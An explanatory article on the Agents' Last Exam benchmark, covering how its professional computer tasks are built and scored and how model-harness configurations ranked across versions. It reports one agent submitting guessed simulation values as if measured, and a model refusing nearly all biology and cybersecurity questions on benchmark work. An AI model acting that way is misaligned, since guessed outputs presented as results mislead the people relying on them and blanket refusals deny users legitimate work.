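# How frontier AI agents scored on Agents' Last Exam, by model and difficulty

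## What is Agents' Last Exam, and what does it ask an agent to do?

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) is a benchmark that tests AI agents on professional computer work. For each task, the agent gets some files, a computer with the relevant software and a description of what a professional would have to hand over, such as a financial workbook, a circuit-board layout, a composited video clip or a set of judgements on chest X-rays. Each task has its own scoring program. Yiyou Sun, Xinyang Han and colleagues (2026) released the benchmark in June 2026, with contributions from more than 250 experts from universities and companies. Sun and Han work at the Center for Responsible and Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) at the University of California, Berkeley.

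Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the first version, *Agents' Last Exam*, lists RDI and the RDI Foundation, a separate body, as joint leads. Snorkel AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, part-funded the work, and two of its staff are on the organising team.

### Why its authors built it

AI systems have beaten world champions at games and done well in olympiad mathematics and competitive programming, yet their effect on economic output has been small. Sun and colleagues attribute this largely to benchmarks. They argue that developers improve what popular benchmarks measure, as happened in computer vision after the image collection ImageNet appeared, and that finance, law and manufacturing have had no comparable benchmark. Sun and Han made the same argument in a June talk, transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026). They said that computing and mathematics, the fields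 where agent benchmarks cluster, make up about 7% of the US job market, and conceded that much of the other 93% is physical work or otherwise beyond an agent's reach. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and firms could also be slow to adopt capable systems for reasons that no benchmark would fix.

Two earlier benchmarks, OSWorld (desktop applications) and Terminal-Bench (typed commands), score agents automatically but cover only five or six of the 55 fields on ALE's list. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use project-sized work from more fields, 16 and 14 respectively, but need people to grade it. Sun and colleagues found that 16 major benchmarks together had no tasks in 13 of the 55 fields. ALE covers all 55, but this is less impressive than it looks because the list is ALE's own. Sun and colleagues also used a language model to help sort the older benchmarks into these fields.

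The name is based on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. "Last" refers both to a threshold of competence, which an agent would pass by doing sustained work in a profession, and to the edge of what current systems can do. The speaker in the June talk regretted the name and said "Agent's First Exam" would have been more accurate, since he sees the benchmark as a first real attempt to test the workflows that experts perform.

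### Models, harnesses and agents

An *agent* is a *model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working inside a *harness*, such as Codex or Claude Code. A model only produces output such as text, so it needs the harness, which is the software around it, to do things like open files. If someone asks an agent to turn a year of taxi receipts into an expense spreadsheet, the model works out the next step, such as opening the first receipt. The harness opens it, passes the contents back to the model and keeps track of what has happened so far. This repeats until the spreadsheet is finished.

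A *configuration* is a pairing of one model with one harness. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness is one configuration, and GPT-5.5 in the Cursor harness is another. They have separate rows in the results and can get different scores, so a figure quoted as "GPT-5.5's score" is always the score of GPT-5.5 in a specific harness.

Agents can operate a computer by typing instructions at a command line or by using windows and a mouse in a graphical interface (GUI). Many harnesses began as command-line tools and have no view of the screen, while many GUI agents cannot write code or manage files. Professional work often requires both approaches, so ALE targets agents that can use both, which Sun and colleagues call generalist computer-use agents. They compare the model to a brain, screenshots to eyes, tools to hands, and the machine on which everything runs to feet.

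### Where the tasks come from

The list of fields starts from two US government resources. The 2018 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC 2018) divides American work into 867 detailed occupations, and O\*NET describes what people in those occupations do and which tools they use. Sun and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, with a fixed prompt to screen each of O\*NET's 1,016 entries for valuable work that a person can complete at a computer and someone else can check. After they merged variants of the same occupation, 117 occupation codes remained. They grouped these by field, method and type of product into 51 subdomains, and experts reviewed the borderline cases. Four more subdomains cover newer kinds of digital work that the 2018 classification lacks, bringing the total to 55 subdomains in 13 domains.

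Within each subdomain, the group asked experts for projects they had already completed, and wanted three things of a project.

- It should match real practice, down to the software. Architects would typically use Rhino or SolidWorks to turn a 2D drawing into a 3D model, so a task built around AutoCAD would be wrong.
- It should be a whole job. Applying a colour filter to a video is too small. Moving a running cheetah into footage of a race is about right, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out, composite it and match the colours.
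- A program should be able to check the result. "Design an RPG game with monsters" fails here, but reproducing an existing game passes, since code can compare the two games' maps and characters.

The last requirement shapes the benchmark more than the other two. The benchmark either excludes work whose quality is a matter of taste or negotiation, or turns it into an exercise in reproducing an existing result.

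A proposal then goes through five gates:

1. *Recruitment.* An advisory committee helps find specialists in each field. The paper describes its members as industry practitioners, though 13 of the 15 people it names work at universities or research institutes.
2. *Submission.* The expert uploads a past project that took days or weeks. AI tools on the website help to fill in five parts: a description, the input files, the software, the expected product and a way to evaluate it.
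3. *First review.* Reviewers return a verdict like those at academic conferences, from "major revision" to "strong accept".
4. *Implementation.* Engineers build a runnable version, write the scoring code and do a trial run. If something is missing, the task goes back to the expert.
5. *Final quality control.* An expert committee checks that the reference answer is correct, that the scoring is neither too strict nor too lenient, and that the agent has enough information to reach the answer.

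One chain of manufacturing work from the June talk, for example, goes from a 2D blueprint to a 3D model, then to a simulation of where a plastic phone shell might fail under heat, and finally to the paths a cutting machine should follow to avoid colliding with the piece.

### How many tasks there are, and how many the agents tried

ALE distinguishes a *task workflow*, one kind of job with its own scoring program, from a *task*, one runnable case of that job. For example, the workflow for machine-cutting paths has 18 tasks, each with a different workpiece. Sun and colleagues report 960 workflows and 1,490 tasks. They also say that 960 of the tasks came from outside submissions and that they commissioned the other 530. The repeated 960 may be a coincidence, but the workflow count is less reliable than the task count.

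Of the 1,490 tasks, 150 are public and 1,017 are private. The remaining 323, about a fifth of the total, were still waiting for quality control.

**The comparison of agents used only the public set.** The published pass rates are therefore averages over roughly 150 tasks, not the full benchmark, which the June talk put at 1,500 tasks and the Snorkel AI leaderboard page puts at more than 1,500, growing toward 5,000. Sun and colleagues ran only Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the full pool as well, to see whether the public tasks were representative.

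The number of public tasks varies slightly. The paper gives 150 when it describes the release and 152 when it describes the evaluation, and the archived leaderboard has 147. A later revision, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has 122 public tasks. Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine have 19 each. Law has two and the social sciences have one, so ALE covers many fields but some of them very thinly.

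The group keeps most tasks private because models train on public text, and a model that saw a task and its answer in training could score well without being able to do the job. It plans to move private tasks into the public set about every six months to replace old ones. Anyone can download the input files for the public tasks, but the answers must be requested through a form, and staff approve each request by hand. The terms on Berkeley RDI's *Agents Last Exam*, the page that holds the answers, forbid training on them, passing them on or showing them to an agent during a test.

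### One run from start to finish

In one task, the agent uses Moldex3D, an engineering program, to simulate how molten plastic fills a mould with four cavities. It gets a prepared project, a file of process settings and an empty results template. It has to open the project, apply the settings, run the filling, packing, cooling and warping analyses, and write the resulting pressures, forces, times, volume and weight into a results file.

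Before the agent starts, the task's own code sets up a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that runs on a remote server (Google's cloud, in these tests). It copies the input files there and launches the software. Some tasks run on Windows and some on Linux. The default machine is modest, with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, and tasks such as 3D rendering get a graphics processor as well. Each machine has the same four folders:

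- `input` holds the files that the agent may read but not change.
- `software` holds the installed programs.
- `output` is the only folder in which the agent may leave its work.
- `reference` holds the correct answer. The agent has no access to it during the run.

The agent receives the task description and a few technical details, such as file paths. The harness then works in a loop. It passes the current state to the model, carries out the action the model picks and returns the result. In the mould task, an action might be clicking on a menu, typing a number, running a command that lists the files in a folder or taking a screenshot to see whether the simulation has finished. Long jobs produce more material than a model can take in at once, so the harness removes old results and summarizes earlier steps.

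Most harnesses come with tools for files, typed commands and web searches. Sun and colleagues added the same 14 desktop tools to each harness so that every agent could also use graphical programs. Five tools control the keyboard and six control the mouse, including dragging and scrolling. The other three are for taking a screenshot, reporting the cursor's position and waiting. A few models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, cannot process images, so they pass the screen work to a second model that can.

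The agent doesn't have to use the mouse, because the score depends on the output. In the June talk, the speaker described biology tasks that agents passed by reading the data files from the command line instead of using the 3D brain viewer, and he was content with that.

An agent has up to five hours to do a job that took an expert days or weeks. If the agent hasn't stopped by then, the harness halts it, and the scoring program grades whatever is in the `output` folder on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 3.8% of runs hit the limit.

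### The three tiers

One run of a leading agent costs $3 to $10 on average and takes from tens of minutes to hours. Sun and colleagues therefore divided the public tasks into three tiers, so that other groups can run only the tiers that suit their budget and purpose.

| Tier | Tasks | Of which on Linux | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 47 | Work that leading agents can partly complete |
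| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 42 | At least one task from every subdomain |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 20 | The hardest work, on which most agents pass nothing |
| *Sum of the tiers* | *160* | *109* | |
| *Distinct tasks* | *152* | *105* | |

Of the three tiers, Near-Term and Last-Exam differ in difficulty, while Full-Spectrum is a sample for breadth, with 55 tasks for 55 subdomains, and its difficulty depends on those tasks. Sun and colleagues describe Near-Term and Last-Exam by how well agents did on them, and give no independent measure of difficulty, such as the hours an expert would need. A pass rate near zero on Last-Exam therefore partly reflects how they describe the tier. Changes in that rate as new models arrive are more informative than its starting level.

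Sometimes a task is harder because it is larger. In one Full-Spectrum task, the agent has to download 300 Chinese company reports and extract details of each firm's core technical staff into a single workbook. The Last-Exam version has 1,500 reports.

The tiers add up to 160 tasks, but only 152 are distinct, so some tasks almost certainly sit in two tiers, though Sun and colleagues don't say so. Going by the published percentages, GPT-5.5 passed 22 Near-Term tasks, 13 Full-Spectrum tasks and one Last-Exam task in ALE-Claw, a stripped-down harness that the group wrote itself. That makes 36 passes, yet its overall pass rate of 23.0% corresponds to 35 out of 152, so one success must count in two tiers. The Linux tasks also add up to 109 across the tiers, though only 105 are distinct. The most likely reason is that Full-Spectrum needs a task from every subdomain, and the group reused tasks from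 other tiers where a subdomain had few public ones. Averaging the three tier results, even weighted by size, therefore gives a slightly different figure from the published overall pass rate, which counts each task once.

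## How is a task scored, and what counts as a pass?

The scoring program compares the agent's files with the reference answer and gives a score of up to 1 for full credit. The score is 0 if the `output` folder is empty or its files have the wrong structure, whether the agent ran out of time, refused the task or saved its work in the wrong place.

For 88.5% of the released workflows, the scoring program runs on the computer that manages the test, so other people can review the code and rerun it on saved output. Scoring the other 11.5% requires software that is only on the agent's virtual machine, such as PowerMill, which plans the paths of cutting machines.

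### What the program compares

Sun and colleagues list seven kinds of comparison. Most workflows combine at least two of them.

| Comparison | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Checks a short answer character by character, or checks its hash (a digital fingerprint) | A secret code hidden in a piece of software |
| Table of values | Compares each field with the reference and gives credit within a set tolerance | Figures from a company's annual filing |
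| 3D geometry | Measures the distance between two surfaces | A machined part |
| Replayed state | Puts the agent's system through a fixed sequence and compares where it ends up | An energy simulation of a building |
| Image | Asks an AI model about the agent's image and the reference image | Screenshots of a reproduced game |
| Text | Asks an AI model to apply a list of criteria | The written part of a report on a company's shares |
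| Running program | Runs the agent's program on test data it has not seen | A data-processing pipeline |

Many tasks have more than one right answer. In the June talk, the speaker said that experts set an acceptable range for numerical answers, and any answer within it gets full credit. For a cutting path, the scoring program checks conditions such as the final shape and the absence of collisions, so any path that meets them can pass. If a task has a few distinct right answers, the group keeps a pool of accepted answers. Some scoring programs also give partial credit for milestones, so an agent that downloads the right file as its first step can earn some credit even if every later step fails.

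The program then combines these comparisons into one number. Some programs take a weighted sum, using weights the expert chose. Others average the answers to a set of yes/no questions, or pair each of the agent's files with a reference file and average the results. The most common method, which can include any of these, is *gate-and-score*.

### Gate-and-score

A gate is a condition that the output must meet before the program measures its quality. If the output fails the gate, the task scores 0, however good the rest of the work is. Sun and colleagues use gates to stop agents from earning credit for work that resembles the reference but breaks a basic requirement.

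Their standard example is the machining task, where the agent plans how a machine should cut a part from a block of material. The scoring program first uses PowerMill to check whether the tool would collide with anything or gouge the part. If the plan is clear, the program simulates the cutting, samples 10,000 points on the surfaces and measures how far the finished part is from the reference shape:

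score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

Suppose 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 96% are within 2.0 mm (these shares are invented). The score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.96 = 0.848. The agent doesn't pass, because a pass requires full credit. If the same plan includes one collision, the score is 0.

The two terms overlap because a point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm. Each point therefore earns full credit within 0.3 mm, 30% credit between 0.3 and 2.0 mm, and no credit beyond 2.0 mm. A perfect score requires every sampled point to be within 0.3 mm.

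The zero for a collision makes sense, since a collision could ruin the part or damage the machine. Other gates are more administrative. One music task gives 0 if the PDF of the sheet music is missing, before the program compares any notes. A colleague would just ask for the file. A zero on a gated task can therefore mean anything from useless work to good work that lacks one required item.

Sun and colleagues scanned the scoring code to estimate how common gates are, and found that the great majority of programs have at least two points where they can return 0 before they measure quality. This probably overstates the number of gates like the collision check, because most programs return 0 at the start if a reference file is missing, and many return 0 if the agent produced nothing.

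### Partial credit in the mould task

The mould-filling task from the previous section has gates that are easy to pass. The program rejects the results file only if it is missing, malformed or contains no values. Otherwise, it compares each number with a hidden result from the simulation software and gives credit if they are within 1% of each other. If the numbers are poor, the agent can get a little credit for its saved project files instead.

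Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 on one of these tasks. It navigated Moldex3D, set up the simulation and submitted a results file, but it had estimated some of the values instead of reading them from a completed simulation.

An engineer who received this file would not know which numbers came from the simulation and which were guesses, and would probably have to run it all again, so a score of 0.476 doesn't mean that about half the job was done. The scoring program checks only whether a number is close enough, so a lucky guess within 1% gets the same credit as a measurement.

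### Why the pass rate and the mean score differ

The *pass rate* is the share of tasks that received full credit. The *mean score* is the average of all task scores, including partial credit, on a scale from 0 to 100. The machining example would count as 84.8 in the mean score, and the mould run counted as 47.6, but neither would count as a pass.

Sun and colleagues define a pass as "full credit", and Snorkel AI calls it "strict success" on its archived leaderboard. Neither gives a numerical cutoff. Both terms probably mean a score of exactly 1.0, though the code could round scores or accept ones slightly below 1. The difference could matter in a few cases, such as the machining task, where the score is 0.99993 if one point out of 10,000 is 0.4 mm off and the rest are within 0.3 mm.

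An agent's mean score can be much higher than its pass rate. GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, Sun and colleagues' own harness, had a mean score of 45.8, the highest of the 16 configurations they compared on cost, but it passed only 23.0% of the tasks. If each pass is worth 100 points, the passes account for 23.0 of the 45.8 points. The other 22.8 come from partial credit on the 77% of tasks it failed, an average of about 30 points per failed task.

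The same calculation for each tier, using the archived leaderboard's figures for this configuration, gives:

| Tasks | Pass rate | Mean score | Average score on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 32.8% | 67.4 | about 51 |
| Full-Spectrum | 23.6% | 41.1 | about 23 |
| Last-Exam | 2.6% | 12.8 | about 10 |
| All | 23.0% | 45.8 | about 30 |

When the agent failed Near-Term tasks, much of its output was typically still correct, but on Last-Exam tasks it usually got little right. The pass rate alone would not show this difference, although an average score of 51 could come from many half-right answers or from a mix of near misses and zeros.

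Configurations with the same pass rate can have different mean scores. Five configurations on the archived leaderboard passed 27% of the tasks, with mean scores from 45.1 (Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code) to 52.9 (MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Codex). Failed tasks averaged about 25 points for the first and 35 for the second. The gap between pass rate and mean score has not closed as agents have improved. The leader on Snorkel AI's version 1.1 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw, has a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4, so its failed tasks average about 58 points. Version 1.1 has a different set of tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

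The pass rate better indicates whether someone could use the work as it stands, but it treats a near miss the same as an empty folder. The mean score picks up smaller improvements, but it averages scores that mean different things on different tasks. A score of 0.5 might mean that half the fields in a table are right, or that a part has the right general shape but is too inaccurate to use. Anyone quoting an ALE result should say which measure it is, because "77%" and "46%" can describe the same set of runs.

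### How much an AI judge decides

In 93.2% of the released workflows, code alone determines the score. The other 6.8% use an AI model as a judge, mostly to assess images in work such as rendered scenes, textures and animation. Sun and colleagues got these figures by searching the scoring programs for calls to their shared judging functions. The search could miss programs that call a model in some other way, so 6.8% may be slightly low. It also doesn't measure how much of a task's score depends on the judge.

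The public descriptions are less precise. Snorkel AI says on both of its leaderboard pages that ALE uses deterministic graders, "not LLM-as-a-judge", which is true of most workflows but not all. The group's launch comment on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, also describes the graders as deterministic code and adds that there is no human judge.

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding AI judges where they can:

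- Judge models change from one release to the next, and a new version could reorder the agents without anyone noticing.
- A general question such as "does this look right?" is too soft to separate a nearly correct result from a correct one.
- Anyone with the saved output can run a code check again, without paying for a model.

If an expert proposes a task that only a model's overall opinion could score, the reviewers send it back for redesign or drop it.

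Where a judge is unavoidable, the task's author writes narrow yes/no questions, and code combines the answers. In one task, the agent must rebuild an existing game in RPG Maker XP. The first question is a gate that checks whether the screenshot shows the program's orange, sun-like icon in the corner of the window. The judge then compares the map layout and the player's status with the original game. A sound-design task has a gate that checks whether a screenshot shows music software with content in it, so an agent can't get credit for an unrelated picture.

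Some questions are less narrow. In the 3D modelling tasks, the judge decides whether the final material looks "acceptable enough to pass", and in an animation task, whether the poses look natural. These questions leave room for taste, even though they come with a reference and ask for a yes or no. Sun and colleagues record the judge model and prompt with each result, which helps others check a verdict but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

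### Errors in scoring programs

A scoring program can return the same score every time and still be wrong, as has happened with other agent benchmarks. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, have accepted fixes that didn't resolve the bug. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, has counted empty responses as successes.

In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues at Scale AI, which builds training data and evaluations, looked for such errors. They name ALE as a benchmark that relies on scoring programs but tested OSWorld 2.0 and their own office tasks instead, so their results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in ALE.

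In the main experiment, coding models wrote 603 checks, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. The researchers then took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document, an error that would make the document worthless. None of the 38 altered documents failed. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13, a check caught the error, but because the score is a weighted average, it fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

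ALE's strict pass rate would protect against the second problem, because a pass requires full credit and even a 0.4% loss rules that out. It would not protect against the first, because an answer can still pass with an error that no check catches. ALE's engineers and experts review each scoring program, which may make missed errors rarer, but Sun and colleagues publish no error rate and describe no test in which they deliberately damaged correct answers.

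Shi and colleagues recommend gates on the most important facts, with partial credit for the rest. ALE's machining task follows this approach, but the mould task's gates check only that the file is usable, so an agent that gets a critical pressure wrong loses only that field's share of the score.

Scoring programs can also be too strict. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to arrange a meeting, and a small difference in timing or formatting scores zero, the same as doing nothing. ALE's tolerances and acceptable ranges reduce this risk if the expert set them sensibly.

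AI judges can be unreliable. Scale AI's judge gave three identical copies of one output scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. It also gave a correct financial memo only 0.5, because the software that fed it the document had left out the charts. Once a vision model processed the charts, the memo scored 0.98. Both results support ALE's preference for scoring with code and are a reason for caution about the visual tasks that an AI judge still scores.

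One of ALE's safeguards could produce false failures. Most scoring programs return 0 if a reference file is missing, which prevents a badly configured test from inflating a score. But that 0 looks the same as a failure by the agent, even though the benchmark is at fault. Sun and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Snorkel AI also doesn't explain why the public set shrank from 147 tasks to 122 in version 1.1, so it is unclear whether faulty scoring was a reason.

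## Which agents were tested, and what share of the tasks did they pass?

The best agent in the June 2026 results, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, passed 24.0% of the public tasks, or 36 to 37 of 152. The weakest, Grok 4.3 in the OpenClaw harness, passed 4.3%, or six to seven. (Some configurations ran more than once and their pass rates are averages, so they don't always come to a whole number of tasks.)

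Sun and colleagues tested 34 agent configurations. Fifteen pair a model with either a commercial harness or the group's own harness, ALE-Claw. Another 14 use OpenClaw with different models, so that only the model varies. The last five were tested only on the Linux tasks.

### The June results

Several of the harnesses come from companies that train models: Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, Gemini CLI from Google and Grok CLI from xAI. Cursor and Droid are coding tools that can run models from more than one developer. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model.

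The main results from June included a mean score for each tier but not for the whole set, so the mean scores below come from Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, which covers the same tasks. Some of the leaderboard's pass rates differ from June's, so the table shows both. Each mean score goes with the leaderboard's later pass rate.

| Harness | Model | Pass rate, June | Pass rate, archived leaderboard | Mean score, archived leaderboard |
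|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 26.6% | 47.9 |
| ALE-Claw | GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 23.0% | 45.8 |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 25.7% | 48.7 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 21.4% | 40.7 |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 20.4% | 20.4% | 39.5 |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.4% | 21.1% | 42.5 |
| Droid | GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 19.7% | 39.2 |
| ALE-Claw | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.4% | 18.4% | 40.5 |
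| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.8% | 16.4% | 32.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 27.0% | 45.1 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.2% | 13.8% | 35.8 |
| Droid | Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.8% | 13.5% | 31.7 |
| ALE-Claw | GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 28.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 7.2% | not listed | about 12 |
| Grok CLI | Grok 4.3 | 6.6% | 7.2% | 21.3 |

The "about 12" for GPT-5.4 in Codex is an estimate from its June tier scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each tier. For configurations whose results didn't change, this method comes within about one point of the published mean.

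Most agents' results changed by no more than one task, but three rose further. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code went from 24 tasks to 41, which moves it from joint ninth in this table to first. The estimated cost of its runs also roughly doubled, from about $1,900 to $3,985, so the new figure almost certainly comes from a new run rather than a scoring correction. Claude Fable 5 rose by 3.7 points, also at a much higher cost, and GPT-5.5 in Codex rose by 2.6 points. Snorkel AI doesn't explain these changes. In its launch post, Snorkel AI reported a still earlier figure for the best agent, 26%.

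Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some questions, and the older Opus 4.8 then answers instead. According to a DeepLearning.AI article, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of the tasks in its own index, mostly on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. ALE includes work in health and the life sciences, so Fable 5's score may partly reflect refusals or the work of another model. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may not have served the full-strength version during the tests, that a re-run can't guarantee getting it, and that the figures may understate what the model can do.

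### OpenClaw and ALE-Claw

OpenClaw is a harness that works with models from many developers, which makes it useful for comparing those models. It has no built-in screen control, so it depends on the desktop tools that Sun and colleagues added.

ALE-Claw is a simplified version of OpenClaw written for the benchmark. It leaves out features that help a regular user but not an agent doing a single task, such as long-term memory and personal preferences. It keeps one loop of actions, a set of tools, screen control and a way of summarizing earlier steps. "Agents' Last Exam" uses it to test whether these basic parts are enough to match the commercial harnesses.

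With GPT-5.5, ALE-Claw scored within a point of Codex in June. On the archived leaderboard, it took 36 hours to run the tasks, compared with 97 for Codex, at about half the cost. Sun and colleagues describe ALE-Claw's performance as comparable to OpenClaw's with the same model. This holds for GPT-5.5 (23.0% in ALE-Claw, 21.1% in OpenClaw) and roughly for Claude Opus 4.7 (18.4% and 15.1%), but GPT-5.4 passed only 11.8% of tasks in ALE-Claw, compared with 20.5% in OpenClaw.

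The table shows all 14 models in OpenClaw. The pass rates are from June. The mean scores are from the archived leaderboard, except for two that are estimated from tier scores. Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 have pass rates on that leaderboard that differ from the June ones, each higher by about one task.

| Model | Developer | Pass rate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 21.1% | 42.1 |
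| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 20.5% | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 15.1% | 35.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 14.1% | 29.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 14.1% | about 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 12.4% | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 11.8% | 31.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | Zhipu AI | 11.5% | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.9% | about 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 9.2% | 21.7 |
| MiMo v2.5 | Xiaomi | 8.6% | 23.6 |
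| Qwen3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 8.6% | 24.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 5.9% | 14.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 4.3% | 15.8 |

The seven Chinese models passed between 5.9% and 12.4% of the tasks. All scored below the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but three beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, and all seven beat Grok 4.3. MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on a second model to process what was on the screen.

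OpenClaw was also slow. It hit the five-hour limit in 5.7% of its runs, compared with about 1% for the lightest harnesses.

### Command-line agents on the Linux tasks

To include harnesses that work only through typed commands, Sun and colleagues ran four more harnesses with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ALE-CLI, their subset of the 105 Linux tasks. The model passed 13.3% of tasks in ForgeCode, 13.2% in Hermes, 11.9% in Terminus and 9.0% in OpenHands, compared with 16.7% in Claude Code.

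GPT-5.5 in Codex had the best June result on this subset, which excludes tasks that need Windows, at 23.3%. The same configuration scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, an older benchmark of command-line work with about as many tasks, so the ALE subset is much harder for this agent.

### How far scores have risen on the original tasks

Newer models have since attempted the same tasks. The best result on Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard is 38.2%, by Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. That is 58 tasks, compared with 36 or 37 for the June leader. (Snorkel AI describes the original set as 147 tasks, but its percentages only fit 152. No whole number of tasks out of 147 gives 38.2%, for example.)

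These are the main results from models released after the June tests. The cost is an estimate for the whole set.

| Harness | Model | Pass rate | Mean score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2 | $1,340 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3 | $1,100 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Sol | 32.2% | 56.5 | $318 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 32.2% | 55.9 | $1,108 |
| Codex | Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.2% | 55.8 | $428 |
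| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.6% | 53.6 | $772 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.3% | 49.4 | $235 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 29.6% | 55.0 | $91 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 28.3% | 51.6 | $606 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 50.7 | $545 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.8 Max | 27.0% | 52.5 | $486 |
| Grok Build | Grok 4.5 | 27.0% | 51.2 | $337 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Luna | 25.0% | 50.9 | $21 |

The best pass rate rose by 14.2 points from the June figure for GPT-5.5 in Codex, or by 11.6 points from the later figure for the same configuration. The second comparison is probably fairer, since both of its results come from the same leaderboard.

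Cost has changed more than the top score. GPT-5.5 in Codex, the June leader, passed 26.6% of the tasks for about $602, or roughly $4 a task. GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% for $21, or about 14 cents a task, which is almost 30 times less, and had a slightly higher mean score.

Some developers that scored poorly in June also caught up. xAI rose from 6.6% with Grok 4.3 to 27.0% with Grok 4.5, and MiniMax rose from 5.9% to 29.6%. In both cases the harness changed along with the model, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

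### Version 1.1

Snorkel AI says the revised benchmark's 122 public tasks still cover all 55 subdomains, and the two measures are unchanged. Some tasks carried over, including one on extracting data from a company's annual filing and one on finding out why a payment system is failing. Five of the eight sample tasks on the original leaderboard page also appear on the version 1.1 page. Snorkel AI's leaderboard page doesn't list which tasks were added or removed.

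Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 45.9% in a November copy of the version 1.1 leaderboard. The last two columns show how the same model and harness pairs did on the original tasks, for the pairs that have a Snorkel AI result.

| Harness | Model | Pass rate, v1.1 | Mean score, v1.1 | Pass rate, original | Mean score, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Claw | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4 | | |
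| Kimi Code | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4 | | |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6 | 38.2% | 63.2 |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1 | 34.2% | 59.3 |
| Codex | GPT-6.1 Terra | 41.8% | 69.8 | | |
| Claude Code | Hunyuan Hy4 | 41.0% | 70.3 | | |
| ALE-Claw | Gemini 4 Argon | 40.2% | 69.0 | | |
| Muse Code | Muse Wonder 1.0 | 38.5% | 68.4 | | |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36.1% | 65.4 | | |
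| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 35.2% | 63.0 | 28.3% | 51.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4 | 30.6% | 53.6 |
| Codex | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 29.5% | 58.9 | 27.0% | 52.9 |
| Claude Code | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 29.5% | 57.9 | 29.6% | 55.0 |
| ZCode | GLM 5.3 | 26.2% | 54.4 | | |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.7% | 26.5 | 30.3% | 49.4 |

The 45.9% score is not directly comparable with the earlier scores of 24.0% in June and 38.2%, because the test changed as well as the agent. Claude Opus 5.5, the same model on both versions of the test, rose 5.2 points from 38.2% to 43.4% on version 1.1. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9% on that version, 2.5 points higher, a difference of three tasks. About two-thirds of the rise from 38.2% to 45.9% is therefore not due to the newer model.

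The change between versions differed by model, so subtracting five points from every version 1.1 result wouldn't make the scores comparable. GPT-6 Astra gained 8.4 points and Kimi K3 gained 6.9, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost 0.3 points on the pass rate and 5.2 on the mean score. The version 1.1 leaderboard includes none of the June configurations, so it doesn't directly show how the June leader would do on the new set.

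GPT-6 Astra passed 52 tasks in both versions and Kimi K3 passed 43 in both, although version 1.1 has 30 fewer tasks. The revision may have mostly removed tasks that these agents failed. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed nine or ten fewer tasks in version 1.1, which doesn't fit that explanation, and a mixture of old and new tasks could give the same totals by coincidence.

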